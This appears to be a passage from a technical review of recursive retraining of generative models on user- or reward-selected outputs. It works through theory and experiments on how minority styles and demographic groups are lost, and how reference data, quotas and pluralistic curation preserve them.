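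The variance stays above zero while outputs with different rewards remain, so each round shifts the model further toward the outputs users like best. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce, in their original proportions. Variety therefore remains only among outputs tied for the highest reward.

A style's initial share affects how long this takes but not which style wins. With very large K, a style that starts at one output in 1,000 and has a reward 1 higher than everything else makes up more than half of the outputs after seven rounds. People whose taste differs from the curators' lose out, even if their favourite style was once the most common.

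### Style B after several rounds

With very large K, each round multiplies every probability by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds the multiplier is exp(t × r), the same as from tuning the first model with a KL penalty of strength beta = 1/t. Ten rounds are equivalent to a beta of 0.1. Developers set beta when they tune a model, but each round of the retraining loop lowers it automatically.

The table continues the example. In the last column, half of every training set is reference data in which style B makes up 20 per cent.

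| Rounds | K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K | Very large K, half reference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 10.1% | 8.4% | 14.2% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.17% | 12.5% |

A small candidate set slows the loss but doesn't prevent it. Average reward is also a poor warning sign. Between the third and fifth rounds with very large K, style B loses 86 per cent of its remaining share, but style A's share rises only from 98.8 to 99.8 per cent, so users who like A hardly notice a change.

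Small differences in reward matter more over repeated rounds than in a single selection. With very large K, the effect depends only on the reward gap multiplied by the number of rounds. A gap of 0.1 has little effect in one round, but it cuts style B to 8.4 per cent after ten rounds and 0.17 per cent after 50. Slight biases in a reward model, like those in the audits of image scores, could have large effects if developers used the same score to select data for many successive models.

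Even so, one run of ordinary tuning can shift a model as far as 10 to 100 rounds of selection, assuming the typical beta values that Slocum and colleagues report and rewards on the same scale.

### What reference data preserves

Reference data changes the outcome because it returns in every round. If it makes up a share alpha of the training set, then

next share of B = alpha × (B's share of the reference data) + (1 − alpha) × (B's share of the selected outputs).

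The second term can't be negative, so with half reference data, style B can never fall below 10 per cent, however much users dislike it. In the example it settles near 12.5 per cent. At that share, the reference data contributes 10 points and the selected outputs about 2.5, so retraining leaves the share unchanged. If only a tenth of the training set is reference data, the minimum is 2 per cent and style B settles at about 3 per cent.

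This protection is firmer than a KL penalty, which guarantees no minimum share. The floor holds for any number of candidates, K. Ferbach and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the KL divergence between the model and the reference data, but only when the share of reference data exceeds (K − 1)/K, which is half for two candidates and three-quarters for four.

However, the floor depends on style B's share of the reference data. If an aesthetic filter had already cut style B from 20 to 5 per cent of the reference images, a training mix that was half reference data would guarantee it only 2.5 per cent.

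### Tests on small images

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes. In each of ten rounds, their generator produced 50,000 images, and simulated choices reduced these to 2,500 for retraining. The rewards came from a separate image classifier that was 92.4 per cent accurate on real photographs.

In the first experiment, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane. The generator collapsed to aeroplanes, as the theorem predicts.

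The second experiment is more relevant to minorities because its reward was not designed to favour any class. The reward was 15 times the classifier's highest class probability, so it favoured images that were easy to classify. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares became increasingly unequal while precision, a standard measure of image quality, improved. A score meant to capture only clarity can thus push out whatever is hard for the scoring model to recognise.

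Three independent runs gave similar results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the 2,500 images had been a random sample and the generator had copied their shares exactly, a class that started at 10 per cent would typically have moved by about 2 percentage points in ten rounds, in a direction that varied between runs. But Ferbach and colleagues report no run with randomly picked images, so some of the inequality may come from consistent errors by the generator.

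In the third experiment, two-thirds of every training set were real photographs. The class shares stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Simpler tests in which half the data was real gave a similar result. A model that generated points in two crescents kept only the crescent the reward favoured when it was retrained on selected points alone, but kept both when real points were mixed in.

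### Retraining without selection

In the theory, all of the loss comes from selection. When K = 1, there is no selection, so a model that copies its predecessor perfectly never changes. Real models copy imperfectly, so retraining on their outputs could harm minorities even without selection.

Chance is one source of error. Suppose each model learns from 2,500 random outputs of the last and reproduces their style shares exactly. Style B's share typically moves by about 0.8 percentage points in the first round, and is equally likely to rise or fall. Eventually one style disappears, but this takes about 2,500 rounds on average, and one time in five the survivor is style B. Selection changes the shares much faster, and always in the same direction.

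The other source is the model itself, which may be too simple to learn everything in its data. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) found that reuse can do damage quickly. They trained chains of small image generators, each entirely on the previous one's outputs, and used classifiers to label the groups in every generation's images.

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, people labelled male made up 42 per cent of the original data, but their share of the outputs eventually fell to zero. The face generators ran for only five to ten generations, so chance in sampling probably didn't cause the decline.

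This result is weaker evidence about minorities than it seems. Wyllie and colleagues chose which group in CelebA to call "minoritized" after seeing which one the generators lost. Within five generations, the images were also too degraded to train a classifier on, so a gender label may reflect how the software labels blurry images.

Reuse did not always favour the larger group, either. People labelled attractive were a slight majority in CelebA, but the outputs came to show mostly people labelled unattractive. In FairFace, a collection balanced by race and gender, the images deteriorated badly while the group shares held steady. With handwritten digits, the generators converged on something like an 8, or all the digits superimposed. Varying the initial shares of the classes and groups made little difference to that outcome. Reuse seems to favour whatever is easiest for a failing generator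 to produce, which is hard to predict from a group's size.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide such changes. In a related test, Wyllie and colleagues trained chains of 40 digit classifiers, each on labels produced by the one before. Every classifier agreed almost perfectly with its predecessor, but accuracy on the original labels fell by 10 to 15 per cent.

### Quotas in every generation

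Wyllie and colleagues also tried to counter the loss, drawing on algorithmic reparation, the idea that machine learning should be used to redress past discrimination and not merely to equalise error rates. Their method, STAR, sets equal quotas for every combination of group and class in each training batch. It draws more images than the batch needs, usually 25 per cent more, fills each quota as far as those images allow, and fills any remaining places at random.

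Wyllie and colleagues applied STAR either to the generators or to classifiers trained on the generators' images. In all four datasets, applying it to the generators preserved the balance of groups and classes better. In CelebA, using STAR on the generators also gave a better balance than no intervention, but the shares were still unequal. In FairFace, the generators produced too few images of people from the smallest combinations of race and age to fill the quotas. Quotas also depend on correct labels, and the FairFace race classifier was right only 62 per cent of the time on real photographs. Another risk is that images from a small group pass through training more often, which may make that part of the data deteriorate faster.

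The limit on extra images would matter even more when the quota has to counteract users' choices. Suppose a batch needs 100 images and style B makes up 20 per cent of the outputs. A pool of 125 contains about 25 images in style B, so the quota can raise its share of the batch only to 25 per cent. If users' choices have already cut style B to 8.4 per cent, a pool of the same size can raise it only to 10.5 per cent. Keeping it at 20 per cent would then take a pool of nearly 240.

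Mixing in real data slowed the deterioration considerably. But Wyllie and colleagues also simulated people leaving when a system serves them badly, which changes the real data. The theory leaves out this effect because its reference data is fixed. A developer who relies on a steady supply of new human-made data may get less of it from a badly served group just when it is most needed.

### Fairness collapse in a language model

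In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on those without selecting any by preference, and repeated the process for five rounds.

The model produced the biographies in two ways. For seeded text, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, so about half of the text was still human-written. For few-shot text, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human-written examples.

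To measure bias, they gave the model human biographies and asked it to choose between two related professions, such as attorney and paralegal. For each profession, they subtracted its accuracy on women from its accuracy on men. The opportunity gap combines these differences:

opportunity gap = square root of the average of (accuracy on men − accuracy on women)².

The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing gets about 25 per cent. All three versions share the same first round, which used human text. A control model kept training on the human biographies.

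| Training round | Human text: gap | MMLU | Seeded: gap | MMLU | Few-shot: gap | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 38.2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 36.3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 34.6 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 6 | – | – | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

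With seeded text, the gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds of retraining on synthetic data. The model became much worse at recognising male nurses. Its accuracy on them was 9 percentage points lower than on female nurses at first and 43 points lower by the end. For attorneys, the gap in men's favour grew from 21 to 49 points, as the model increasingly mistook female attorneys for paralegals.

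Proskurina and colleagues call this fairness collapse and argue that it appears before the usual signs that a model is deteriorating. Perplexity did improve, from 16.1 to 10.6, as the gap grew. But they measured it on each round's own training text, and a model easily predicts text it has written. Perplexity also improved in the control, so it is a poor guide to whether the model was deteriorating.

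The MMLU scores support their claim only in the first synthetic round, when the seeded model's gap rose and its MMLU score barely moved. The gap jumped most three rounds later, but by then the score had fallen substantially. Synthetic text didn't cause most of that fall, since after five rounds of training the control scored 34.6 and the seeded model 33.8. The main cause was probably repeated training on a narrow set of biographies. The two models differed much more clearly in the gap, which was 12.6 for the control and 20.4 for the seeded model.

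With few-shot text, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell almost to where it began. The fall was not a recovery, because the model's exam score had dropped to the level of guessing and it also identified professions less accurately. A model that can't tell nurses from physicians may treat men and women more equally only because it is wrong about both.

Proskurina and colleagues also ran versions in which training restarted from the same model each round, so only the synthetic text carried over. The gap still grew, to 17.9 with seeded text and 18.9 with few-shot text. Across all four versions, all 20 rounds on synthetic text had a larger gap than any round on human text. This is good evidence that the synthetic text increased the bias. It is less certain that the bias keeps building from round to round, because in some versions most of the increase came at once. Figures for single professions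 were also erratic. For example, the physicians' gap went from 5 to 44 points and back down to 12 in consecutive rounds.

### How much of the loss is due to selection

These experiments used different models and measures, so we can't use them to calculate what percentage each cause contributes. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) come closest to a comparison in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave language models an artificial trait, such as a mystical tone or a belief in luck, and trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs.

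With plain reuse, the traits usually stayed about as strong or faded. In 270 runs with free-form documents, only 12 showed a trait growing by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Growth was also sensitive to small changes. In one series of chat experiments, a trait that grew strongly with 24 initial examples nearly disappeared with 26. With 250 or more examples per round, a mystical tone persisted without growing. An unusual style can therefore survive repeated imitation if each new model is trained on enough of it.

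Roe and colleagues then used direct preference optimization, always treating the latest model's outputs as preferred to the original model's. Traits often grew to an extreme when each round continued from the previous model, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original.

This experiment does not show that restarting makes selection harmless, because nobody in it picked the most or least mystical answers from a set. After a restart, the training data only pushed the original model back towards its latest successor. In the loop that Ferbach and colleagues study, users favour the same kind of output in every round, and the selected data passes the effect on to the next model even if each model starts from scratch.

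Of the two causes, reuse endangers whatever a model copies badly, while selection endangers whatever the curators like less, including styles the model could copy well. The results with faces and biographies show that what a model copies badly can include demographic groups whose members nobody has voted against. For a minority taste, selection is the more predictable threat. A direct test would run the same loop twice, once with users' picks and once with random picks, and compare what disappears.

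### What the theory leaves out

The theorems on selected outputs assume that each model can represent any distribution and learns it exactly from unlimited data. A real model may fail to learn a style that has become rare, so the style would vanish sooner than the formula predicts. But a real model may also change less in each round than exact retraining would require, which would slow the loss.

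The theory also assumes that a single model learns from its own outputs under one fixed reward. Falahati and colleagues instead allow several rewards, Wei and colleagues let users' tastes shift towards what the model produces, and *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) considers several models that learn from one another. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* points out that real curation is also often noisy or deliberately manipulated.

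The theory also leaves out prompts. A Midjourney user who wants an abstract painting can ask for one, and all four candidates may then be abstract. Choosing among them doesn't reduce the share of abstract paintings, though it may narrow the range of abstract styles. The loop most affects requests that don't specify a style, where the model's default determines what people see. Users with a minority taste can still get what they want if they know what to call it and enough examples remain for the model to draw it well.

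## Retraining with several tastes: when a minority share survives

When everyone who selects outputs has the same taste, a retraining loop ends up producing only that taste's favourites. In practice users disagree, and people who prefer style B will keep some of its images in every round. Falahati and colleagues study whether this is enough to preserve style B when no reference data is added back to the training set. They call selection by several tastes pluralistic curation.

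### A taste for each selection

Each selection in their loop works as follows:

- The current model produces K candidates.
- Chance decides whose taste applies: the minority's with probability q, the majority's with probability 1 − q.
- That taste picks one candidate by Bradley-Terry choice.

The next model then learns to reproduce the picked outputs exactly. The selection weight q can represent the share of selections that minority users make, or how much influence a developer decides to give them. Users who pick for themselves create such a loop without anyone having to identify their tastes. A developer who selects with reward models needs a separate reward model for each taste, because one trained on pooled choices acts as a single taste.

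With very large K, the update rule is

next p(x) = p(x) × [q × exp(r_B(x)) / Z_B + (1 − q) × exp(r_A(x)) / Z_A].

Here p(x) is the probability of output x, r_B is the reward function of people who prefer style B, and r_A is that of people who prefer style A. Z_B and Z_A are the current averages of exp(r_B) and exp(r_A) over the model's outputs.

Dividing by Z_B protects the minority. However rare style B becomes, minority users still make a share q of the selections and concentrate them on the few B outputs that remain. Suppose they make 20 per cent of selections and each taste gives its own style a reward 3 higher than the other. If style B makes up 10 per cent of outputs, the next round raises its share to about 14 per cent. If it makes up 30 per cent, the next round cuts its share to about 20 per cent.

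### What the guarantee requires

For each taste, Falahati and colleagues define a region of near-optimal outputs, whose reward is within a small margin of the highest possible. They assume that the two regions don't overlap and that the first model sometimes produces outputs from both. They also assume that every output outside the two regions loses at least a fixed percentage of its probability in every round. Under these assumptions, the model eventually produces almost nothing outside the two regions.

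How the two regions divide the output depends on leakage. A minority user sometimes picks an A output, and a majority user sometimes picks a B output, because Bradley-Terry choice is not perfectly consistent. The leakage kappa of a taste is e to minus the smallest reward gap, on that taste's own scale, between its favourites and the other taste's. If the shares settle, with some of each style left, then

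(q − kappa_B) / (1 − kappa_B) ≤ final share of B ≤ q / (1 − kappa_A),

where kappa_B is the minority's leakage and kappa_A the majority's. As both approach zero, the final share approaches q. With more than two tastes, each one's share likewise approaches its own selection weight.

The guarantee against collapse applies when q is greater than kappa_B and 1 − q is greater than kappa_A. The share of B then eventually stays between the two bounds or arbitrarily close to them, even if it never settles on one value. For a reward gap of 1, kappa is 0.368, so the guarantee covers a minority only if that group makes more than 36.8 per cent of the selections.

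Falahati and colleagues checked the bounds in an idealised simulation, and every final share they report falls within them. A taste with 10 per cent of selections ended with 9.0 to 9.5 per cent of outputs. The check is weaker than it looks, because their table gives identical bounds for favourites at distances of 2 and 4, although leakage should be much lower at the greater distance. They also report that other outputs disappear about ten times faster when the favourites are far apart, but their table shows almost no change in speed.

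### How large the minority must be

The paper gives bounds but no exact final share. The derivation below uses the paper's update rule to find the exact share in the simplest case, where the model has only two styles, every output within a style has the same reward, and both tastes have the same reward gap g.

Only differences in reward matter, so let each taste give its own style a reward of 0 and the other style −g. Then kappa is exp(−g). If b is style B's current share, Z_B is b + kappa × (1 − b), Z_A is 1 − b + kappa × b, and the update rule becomes

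next b = b × [q / (b + kappa × (1 − b)) + (1 − q) × kappa / (1 − b + kappa × b)].

The share stops changing when the expression in square brackets equals 1. Multiplying by both denominators turns this condition into a quadratic equation in b. One solution is b = 1, where style A has already vanished. The other is

b = [q × (1 + kappa) − kappa] / (1 − kappa).

This share is positive only if q is greater than kappa / (1 + kappa). Below that threshold, style B dies out. Above it, a minority's style settles at this share whatever its starting share, provided that the first model produced both styles.

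| Minority's share of selections | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 0% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| 30% | 6.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% | 29.7% |
| 40% | 28.4% | 36.9% | 39.0% | 39.9% |
| Needed to survive | 26.9% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 0.7% |

The threshold is the probability that a majority user who sees one output in each style picks style B. With a gap of 1, it is 26.9 per cent, so a minority survives only if it makes more than 26.9 per cent of the selections.

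Even a surviving minority gets a smaller share of outputs than of selections. The formula multiplies the majority's lead by (1 + kappa) / (1 − kappa), which is 2.16 for a gap of 1 and 1.10 for a gap of 3. If selections split 60 to 40, outputs split about 72 to 28 for a gap of 1 and 61 to 39 for a gap of 3.

Below the threshold, the decline can be slow. When the gap is 1 and the minority makes 20 per cent of selections, a style that starts at 20 per cent of outputs still has 14.8 per cent after one round, 5.4 per cent after five and 1.9 per cent after ten. When everyone shares the majority's taste, only 0.17 per cent remains after five rounds. A developer who looked only at the first few versions might wrongly conclude that the minority's selections were enough to preserve the style.

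If the tastes differ in consistency, the more consistent one gains, regardless of how strongly each group cares. Suppose minority users have a gap of 3 and majority users a gap of 1. The same derivation with two values of kappa shows that the minority then needs only 3.2 per cent of selections to survive, and that a minority with 20 per cent of selections ends with 27.4 per cent of outputs. With the gaps reversed, the minority needs 35.6 per cent of selections to survive.

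A group's weight is its share of all selections, so a less active group counts for less than its share of users. If 20 per cent of users share a taste but each makes half as many selections as other users, their selection weight is only 11.1 per cent. With a gap of 2, their style disappears, although it would have kept 10.6 per cent of outputs if they had been as active as everyone else.

### Small candidate sets

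All these figures assume very large candidate sets. Falahati and colleagues prove that the update for a finite set of K candidates approaches the large-K rule as K grows. In a simple simulation with sets of 16 to 1,024, they found almost identical results from 256 upwards. But people usually choose from far fewer outputs, and under the exact update, such small sets can remove the minority's protection.

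When style B is very rare, a set seldom contains more than one B output. Its average gain per round is then

q × K / [1 + (K − 1) × kappa] + (1 − q) × K × kappa / (K − 1 + kappa),

and style B survives only if this exceeds 1. The table gives the resulting thresholds for two styles and equal reward gaps. "Firm tastes" means that people always pick their own style when they see it.

| Candidate set | Gap 1 | Gap 3 | Firm tastes |
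|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| K = 4 | 38.4% | 27.4% | 25% |
| K = 10 | 31.5% | 13.8% | 10% |
| Very large K | 26.9% | 4.7% | 0% |

With two candidates, users who make less than half of the selections eventually lose their preferred style entirely, however strong their preference. Selection depends only on how often style B beats style A across all users, so the majority's style gains share every round. With a larger set of K candidates, minority users can find a rare B output among many A outputs and boost B's share of their selections by up to a factor of K. If they make a share q of all selections and majority users never pick B, that boost outweighs the loss only when q × K exceeds 1.

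When users choose among four candidates, the number Midjourney showed, a firm taste needs more than a quarter of all selections to survive retraining. A taste with 30 per cent of selections would keep about 12 per cent of outputs, and one with 40 per cent would keep about 32 per cent. Users who rerun a prompt until they get something they like effectively choose from more candidates, which helps to keep rare styles in the data.

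### Bargaining and compromise

Falahati and colleagues interpret the outcome as a weighted version of Nash bargaining. It measures each party's gain from what that party would get without an agreement, raises one gain to the power q and the other to the power 1 − q, and maximises the product. Suppose each taste's fallback is a model that produces only the other taste's favourites. If style B's share is b, the gains are b and 1 − b multiplied by constants, so the outcome maximises

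b^q × (1 − b)^(1 − q).

The maximum is at b = q. The constants, which reflect how much each group stands to gain, drop out. This avoids comparing utilities between groups, but the split then doesn't depend on how much is at stake for each. In the earlier example with answers worth 1 and 5, weighted Nash bargaining gives the same 60/40 split as the proportional rule.

The loop approaches this bargain only as leakage approaches zero. With a gap of 1 and 30 per cent of selections, style B would get 30 per cent of outputs under the bargain, but it gets 6.7 per cent under the loop.

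A different product describes the loop for any amount of leakage. It follows from the large-K update rule that no round can lower

Z_B^q × Z_A^(1 − q).

The loop therefore behaves like a weighted Nash bargain in which each group's utility is the average of exp(reward) and its fallback is zero. For two styles, maximising the weighted product of these utilities gives the same final share as the derivation above.

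This matters for compromises because exp(reward) falls quickly. An output with a reward 1 below that of a group's favourite counts as only 37 per cent as good. Suppose each group gives its own favourite a reward of 0 and the other's favourite −5, and the groups make equal numbers of selections. A compromise that both groups rate at −1 would have a higher average reward than an even mix of the favourites, which averages −2.5. Yet in a model that produces the even mix, the compromise loses 27 per cent of its share each round and eventually disappears.

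With negligible leakage, a compromise gains ground on the two favourites only if

exp(−c_B) + exp(−c_A) > 1,

where c_B and c_A are the amounts by which the compromise falls short of each group's favourite. If it falls equally short for both groups, it must win at least a third of its contests with each favourite. Falahati and colleagues acknowledge that some compromises will grow, which breaks their assumption about outputs outside the two regions. They suggest treating such a compromise as a region of its own.

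Their simplest simulation shows both outcomes. The model generated points on a plane, and each taste favoured points close to its own centre. When the centres were 4 or 6 units apart, the model kept two separate clusters. When they were around 2 units apart, it began to merge the clusters into a compromise. In runs with well-separated centres, the clusters' shares closely followed q, as the theory predicts when leakage is negligible. But the researchers allowed the model exactly two clusters from the tenth round onwards, which made this outcome easier to reach than it would be for a model without that structure.

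### Whether leakage explains the image results

In an image experiment, Falahati and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 loop from Ferbach and colleagues for 25 rounds. Each taste favoured one class, and its reward was the classifier's probability for that class multiplied by a constant, gamma.

The table compares the entropy they report with predictions from the formula for the final share. In the single-class experiment by Ferbach and colleagues, gamma was 5, which gives a reward gap of about 5 between clear images of the two favoured classes. The last column shows a gap of 0.8 for comparison.

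| Minority's share of selections | Reported entropy | Predicted, gap 5 | Predicted, gap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.113 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.036 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.791 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 1.098 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The losses are much more severe than a reward gap of 5 predicts. An entropy of 0.036 means that at least 99.4 per cent of the images belonged to a single class, although the minority taste made 30 per cent of the selections. Leakage could produce such a sharp change between minority shares of 30 and 40 per cent only if the effective reward gap were between about 0.4 and 0.85. Falahati and colleagues don't report gamma for these runs, so a gap that small is possible, but their set-up otherwise follows one in which leakage would be far too low.

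A small candidate set could also explain the break. With a gap of 5, sets of three images would put the survival threshold at 33.6 per cent. The researchers don't report the set size, K, for these runs either. But if each of the 50,000 images generated per round appeared in exactly one of the 2,500 sets, each set held 20 images and the threshold would be only 5.6 per cent.

It is also unclear whether they drew a taste for each selection or once for each round. A single draw per round would explain the collapse at low values of q, but it would also cause a collapse at 50 per cent. Over 25 rounds, an odd number, one taste must have applied in at least one more round than the other. With a gap of 5, that would leave the losing class with less than 1 per cent of the images.

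None of these explanations accounts for the high entropy in the last two rows. If only the two favoured classes remained, entropy could not exceed 0.69. Other classes must still have appeared, or the classifier must have mislabelled poor images. The results therefore show that a sizeable minority taste can disappear from a trained model under pluralistic curation, but they do not show why it disappears.

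In Falahati and colleagues' figures, quality and diversity both improve as q approaches one half. This contradicts their conclusion that q controls a trade-off between the two. They measure quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. FID fell from 90.1 at q = 0.1 to 77.6 at q = 0.5.

As the number of equally weighted tastes rose from two to five, FID fell further, from 77.6 to 35.9, and entropy rose from 1.10 to 1.69. Some improvement would be expected on this test because the real photographs cover ten classes. A generator whose selectors favour five of those classes will resemble the photographs more closely than one whose selectors favour two, even if the individual images are no better.

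### Text lengths and learned rewards

In a text experiment, Falahati and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model for 20 rounds with two tastes, each preferring a different text length and making half of the selections. A text lost one point of reward for each word it was over or under the taste's target length. The further apart the targets were, the higher the entropy of the text lengths stayed.

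The researchers take this as evidence that the model hedges between the two lengths instead of collapsing to a compromise. However, entropy can't distinguish two clusters of lengths from one broad spread. The theory also predicts that entropy should stay at 0.69 once the targets are three or more words apart. With the researchers' settings, the reward gap at three words is already 6, so leakage should be negligible and the model should produce each target length half the time. Entropy probably kept rising with distance because a small model has difficulty writing to an exact length. The experiment also had no minority, since the two tastes had equal weight.

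A test in the appendix uses learned reward models, which is closer to how developers select images. It retrained the CIFAR-10 generator on images chosen using PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic score, separately and in combination.

| Selection | FID after retraining |
|---|---|
| One reward model | About 60 to 72 |
| Two, with equal weight | About 52 to 58 |
| All three, with equal weight | About 44 |

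The variation in each score is more informative about representation. Images kept varying in their aesthetic score mainly when that score was used for selection. When only PickScore and ImageReward were used, this variation fell to about the level seen with a single reward model. Mixing tastes thus protects the tastes included but does little for others. Adding more reward models won't help people whose tastes all the models rate poorly, and the audits of image scores suggest that these models share some biases, such as a preference for attractive faces.

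Falahati and colleagues also retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, for 30 rounds. In each round the model generated 500 texts, and the researchers selected the training data using a helpfulness score, a safety score or an equal mixture of the two. Selecting only for helpfulness made the model less safe, and selecting only for safety made it less helpful. The mixture kept both at competitive levels. With the mixture, about 60 per cent of the model's two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 47 to 49 per cent with the single scores, and its perplexity on unseen text rose to about 6, compared with 8 or 9.

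This evidence is useful for developers with several goals, but less useful for understanding conflicting tastes. One answer can be both helpful and safe, so the model didn't have to preserve two separate kinds of output. The two goals were again weighted equally, so neither was in the minority.

The only baselines reported in the appendix are runs with a single reward. The appendix doesn't compare pluralistic curation with adding reference data or averaging the rewards, the obvious alternatives for a developer.

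### Averaging the rewards

A developer who has a reward model for each taste could combine them into one score:

average reward = q × r_B + (1 − q) × r_A.

If the rewards are averaged, the loop has a single reward, and the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues applies: only the highest-scoring outputs survive. With two styles and an equal reward gap g, style A's average reward is higher by (1 − 2q) × g, where q is the share of selections made with the taste for style B. Style B therefore dies out whenever q is below one half. With a gap of 3 and q at 40 per cent, style B would keep 39 per cent of outputs if a taste were drawn for each selection, but averaging the rewards cuts its odds against style A by 45 per cent in every round.

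Averaging suits disagreements that have a good middle ground, because it is better at finding compromises than drawing a taste for each selection. In the earlier example, the compromise has an average reward of −1, compared with −2.5 for either favourite, so under averaging it would take over completely. Every user would then get a higher average reward than from the even mix. Drawing a taste for each selection suits disagreements with no good middle ground.

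Switching tastes between rounds has the same effect as averaging their rewards, weighted by how many rounds use each taste. With very large K, if n of t rounds use the minority's taste, an output's total multiplier is exp(n × r_B + (t − n) × r_A), whatever the order of the rounds. A developer who alternates tastes between model versions to preserve both would eventually lose the one used less often.

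*Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models* (Falahati, 2026) therefore treats alignment as a problem of designing how preferences are combined. Order does matter when different people filter the same outputs in stages. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) proves an impossibility theorem for this case.

### Disagreement as noise

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* also allows users to disagree, but reaches a different result. It gives each output one underlying reward r(x) and adds a random term ε(x) for each candidate. With very large K, the loop depends only on

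Q(x) = exp(r(x)) × average of exp(ε(x)),

which averages over all the disagreement and takes the place of exp(reward) in the single-taste loop. Without reference data, only the outputs with the highest Q therefore survive.

With two tastes, the minority loses its protection when the reward is drawn independently for each candidate. If each candidate receives the minority's reward with probability q and the majority's otherwise, Q is q + (1 − q) × kappa for style B and 1 − q + q × kappa for style A. With q at 0.3 and a reward gap of 3, style B's odds relative to style A fall by 53 per cent in every round. But if the same taste is used to score the whole candidate set, style B keeps 27.9 per cent of outputs.

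In pluralistic curation, one person with one taste compares all the candidates for each selection, so a fixed share of selections always follows the minority's taste. The noise model instead evaluates each candidate separately, and no selection follows the minority's taste alone. That may fairly describe inconsistent or distracted raters, but it does not describe people who reliably prefer abstract paintings well.

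Without reference data, the outcome in the noise model is also fragile. If two styles have almost the same Q, a tiny change in rewards can reverse which one survives, and the final model may then produce entirely different outputs. Pluralistic curation divides outputs between well-separated tastes more stably. With 20 per cent of selections, reducing the gap from 3 to 2.9 lowers style B's final share only from 16.9 to 16.5 per cent. Within each style, however, small differences in reward still accumulate, so the model may keep abstract paintings but only the few kinds that their admirers like best.

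Reference data can make the noise model stable. The paper proves that the loop converges to a single outcome, whatever model it starts from, if the share of reference data satisfies

alpha > (K − 1) / K.

The proof requires the noise to have the same distribution for every output. The threshold is the same as in the earlier limit on KL divergence. When it is met, each round multiplies the distance from the final outcome by at most K × (1 − alpha). With four candidates (K = 4) and 80 per cent reference data (alpha = 0.8), that factor is 0.8. In this case, changing rewards by up to 0.1 shifts any style's share by at most 10 percentage points.

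The condition is sufficient, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. With unlimited candidates, any positive share of reference data is enough if the data include some of the highest-Q outputs and a few technical conditions hold. A stable outcome may still represent the minority poorly, because it guarantees style B only the share that the reference data supply.

Reference data and selection by several tastes can together preserve a larger minority share than reference data alone. Suppose style B makes up 20 per cent of the reference data, and its supporters make 20 per cent of the selections, with a reward gap of 1. Without reference data, style B would die out. If reference data make up half of every training set, style B settles at 16.0 per cent with very large candidate sets, compared with 12.5 per cent when all selectors prefer style A.

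## Owners who filter first, users whose tastes shift, and models that feed each other

On real platforms, both developers and users select outputs, people may grow to like what they often see, and models learn from one another. The retraining loops described so far leave out all three, and each can make it harder for a minority taste to survive.

### The owner selects, then the public

*The Alignment Game*, by Falahati and colleagues, models selection by two parties, the model's owner and the public. The owner picks outputs by Bradley-Terry choice, and the next model learns from them. The public then picks from the new model's outputs, for example by upvoting or sharing them, and these picks join the data the owner selects from in the next round. Each party has one fixed reward function, and the original data eventually become a negligible share of the total.

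The outcome depends on how much the owner and the public agree about which outputs are best. Suppose a model starts with 30 per cent sunny landscapes, 10 per cent stormy landscapes, 40 per cent portraits and 20 per cent abstract paintings. The table applies the paper's three theorems to this model.

| Favourites | Owner likes best | Public likes best | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Both kinds of landscape | Both kinds of landscape | 75% sunny and 25% stormy landscapes |
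| Overlapping | Sunny landscapes and portraits | Sunny landscapes and abstract paintings | Sunny landscapes |
| Disjoint | Both kinds of landscape | Abstract paintings, then stormy landscapes | Stormy landscapes |

Falahati and colleagues suggest that some disagreement between owner and public may help keep outputs varied, but in their result for overlapping favourites, disagreement reduces variety. If the owner likes both sunny and stormy landscapes best and the public likes only sunny ones best, the stormy ones disappear. They would have survived if the public had shared the owner's preference.

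Under the theorem, the owner controls what can survive in the disjoint case, and the public chooses only within those limits. Falahati and colleagues attribute this to the owner's going first, but their equations don't clearly support it. The equation for the next model includes only the owner's selection. Taken literally, it gives the public no influence, and both kinds of landscape would survive.

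If the public's picks do feed into the next round, the owner gains no advantage from selecting first when candidate sets are very large. The two rewards add up, as they do when tastes alternate between rounds. Suppose the owner gives landscapes a reward of 1 and everything else 0, while the public gives abstract paintings 3, stormy landscapes 1 and everything else 0. Abstract paintings take over because they have the highest total.

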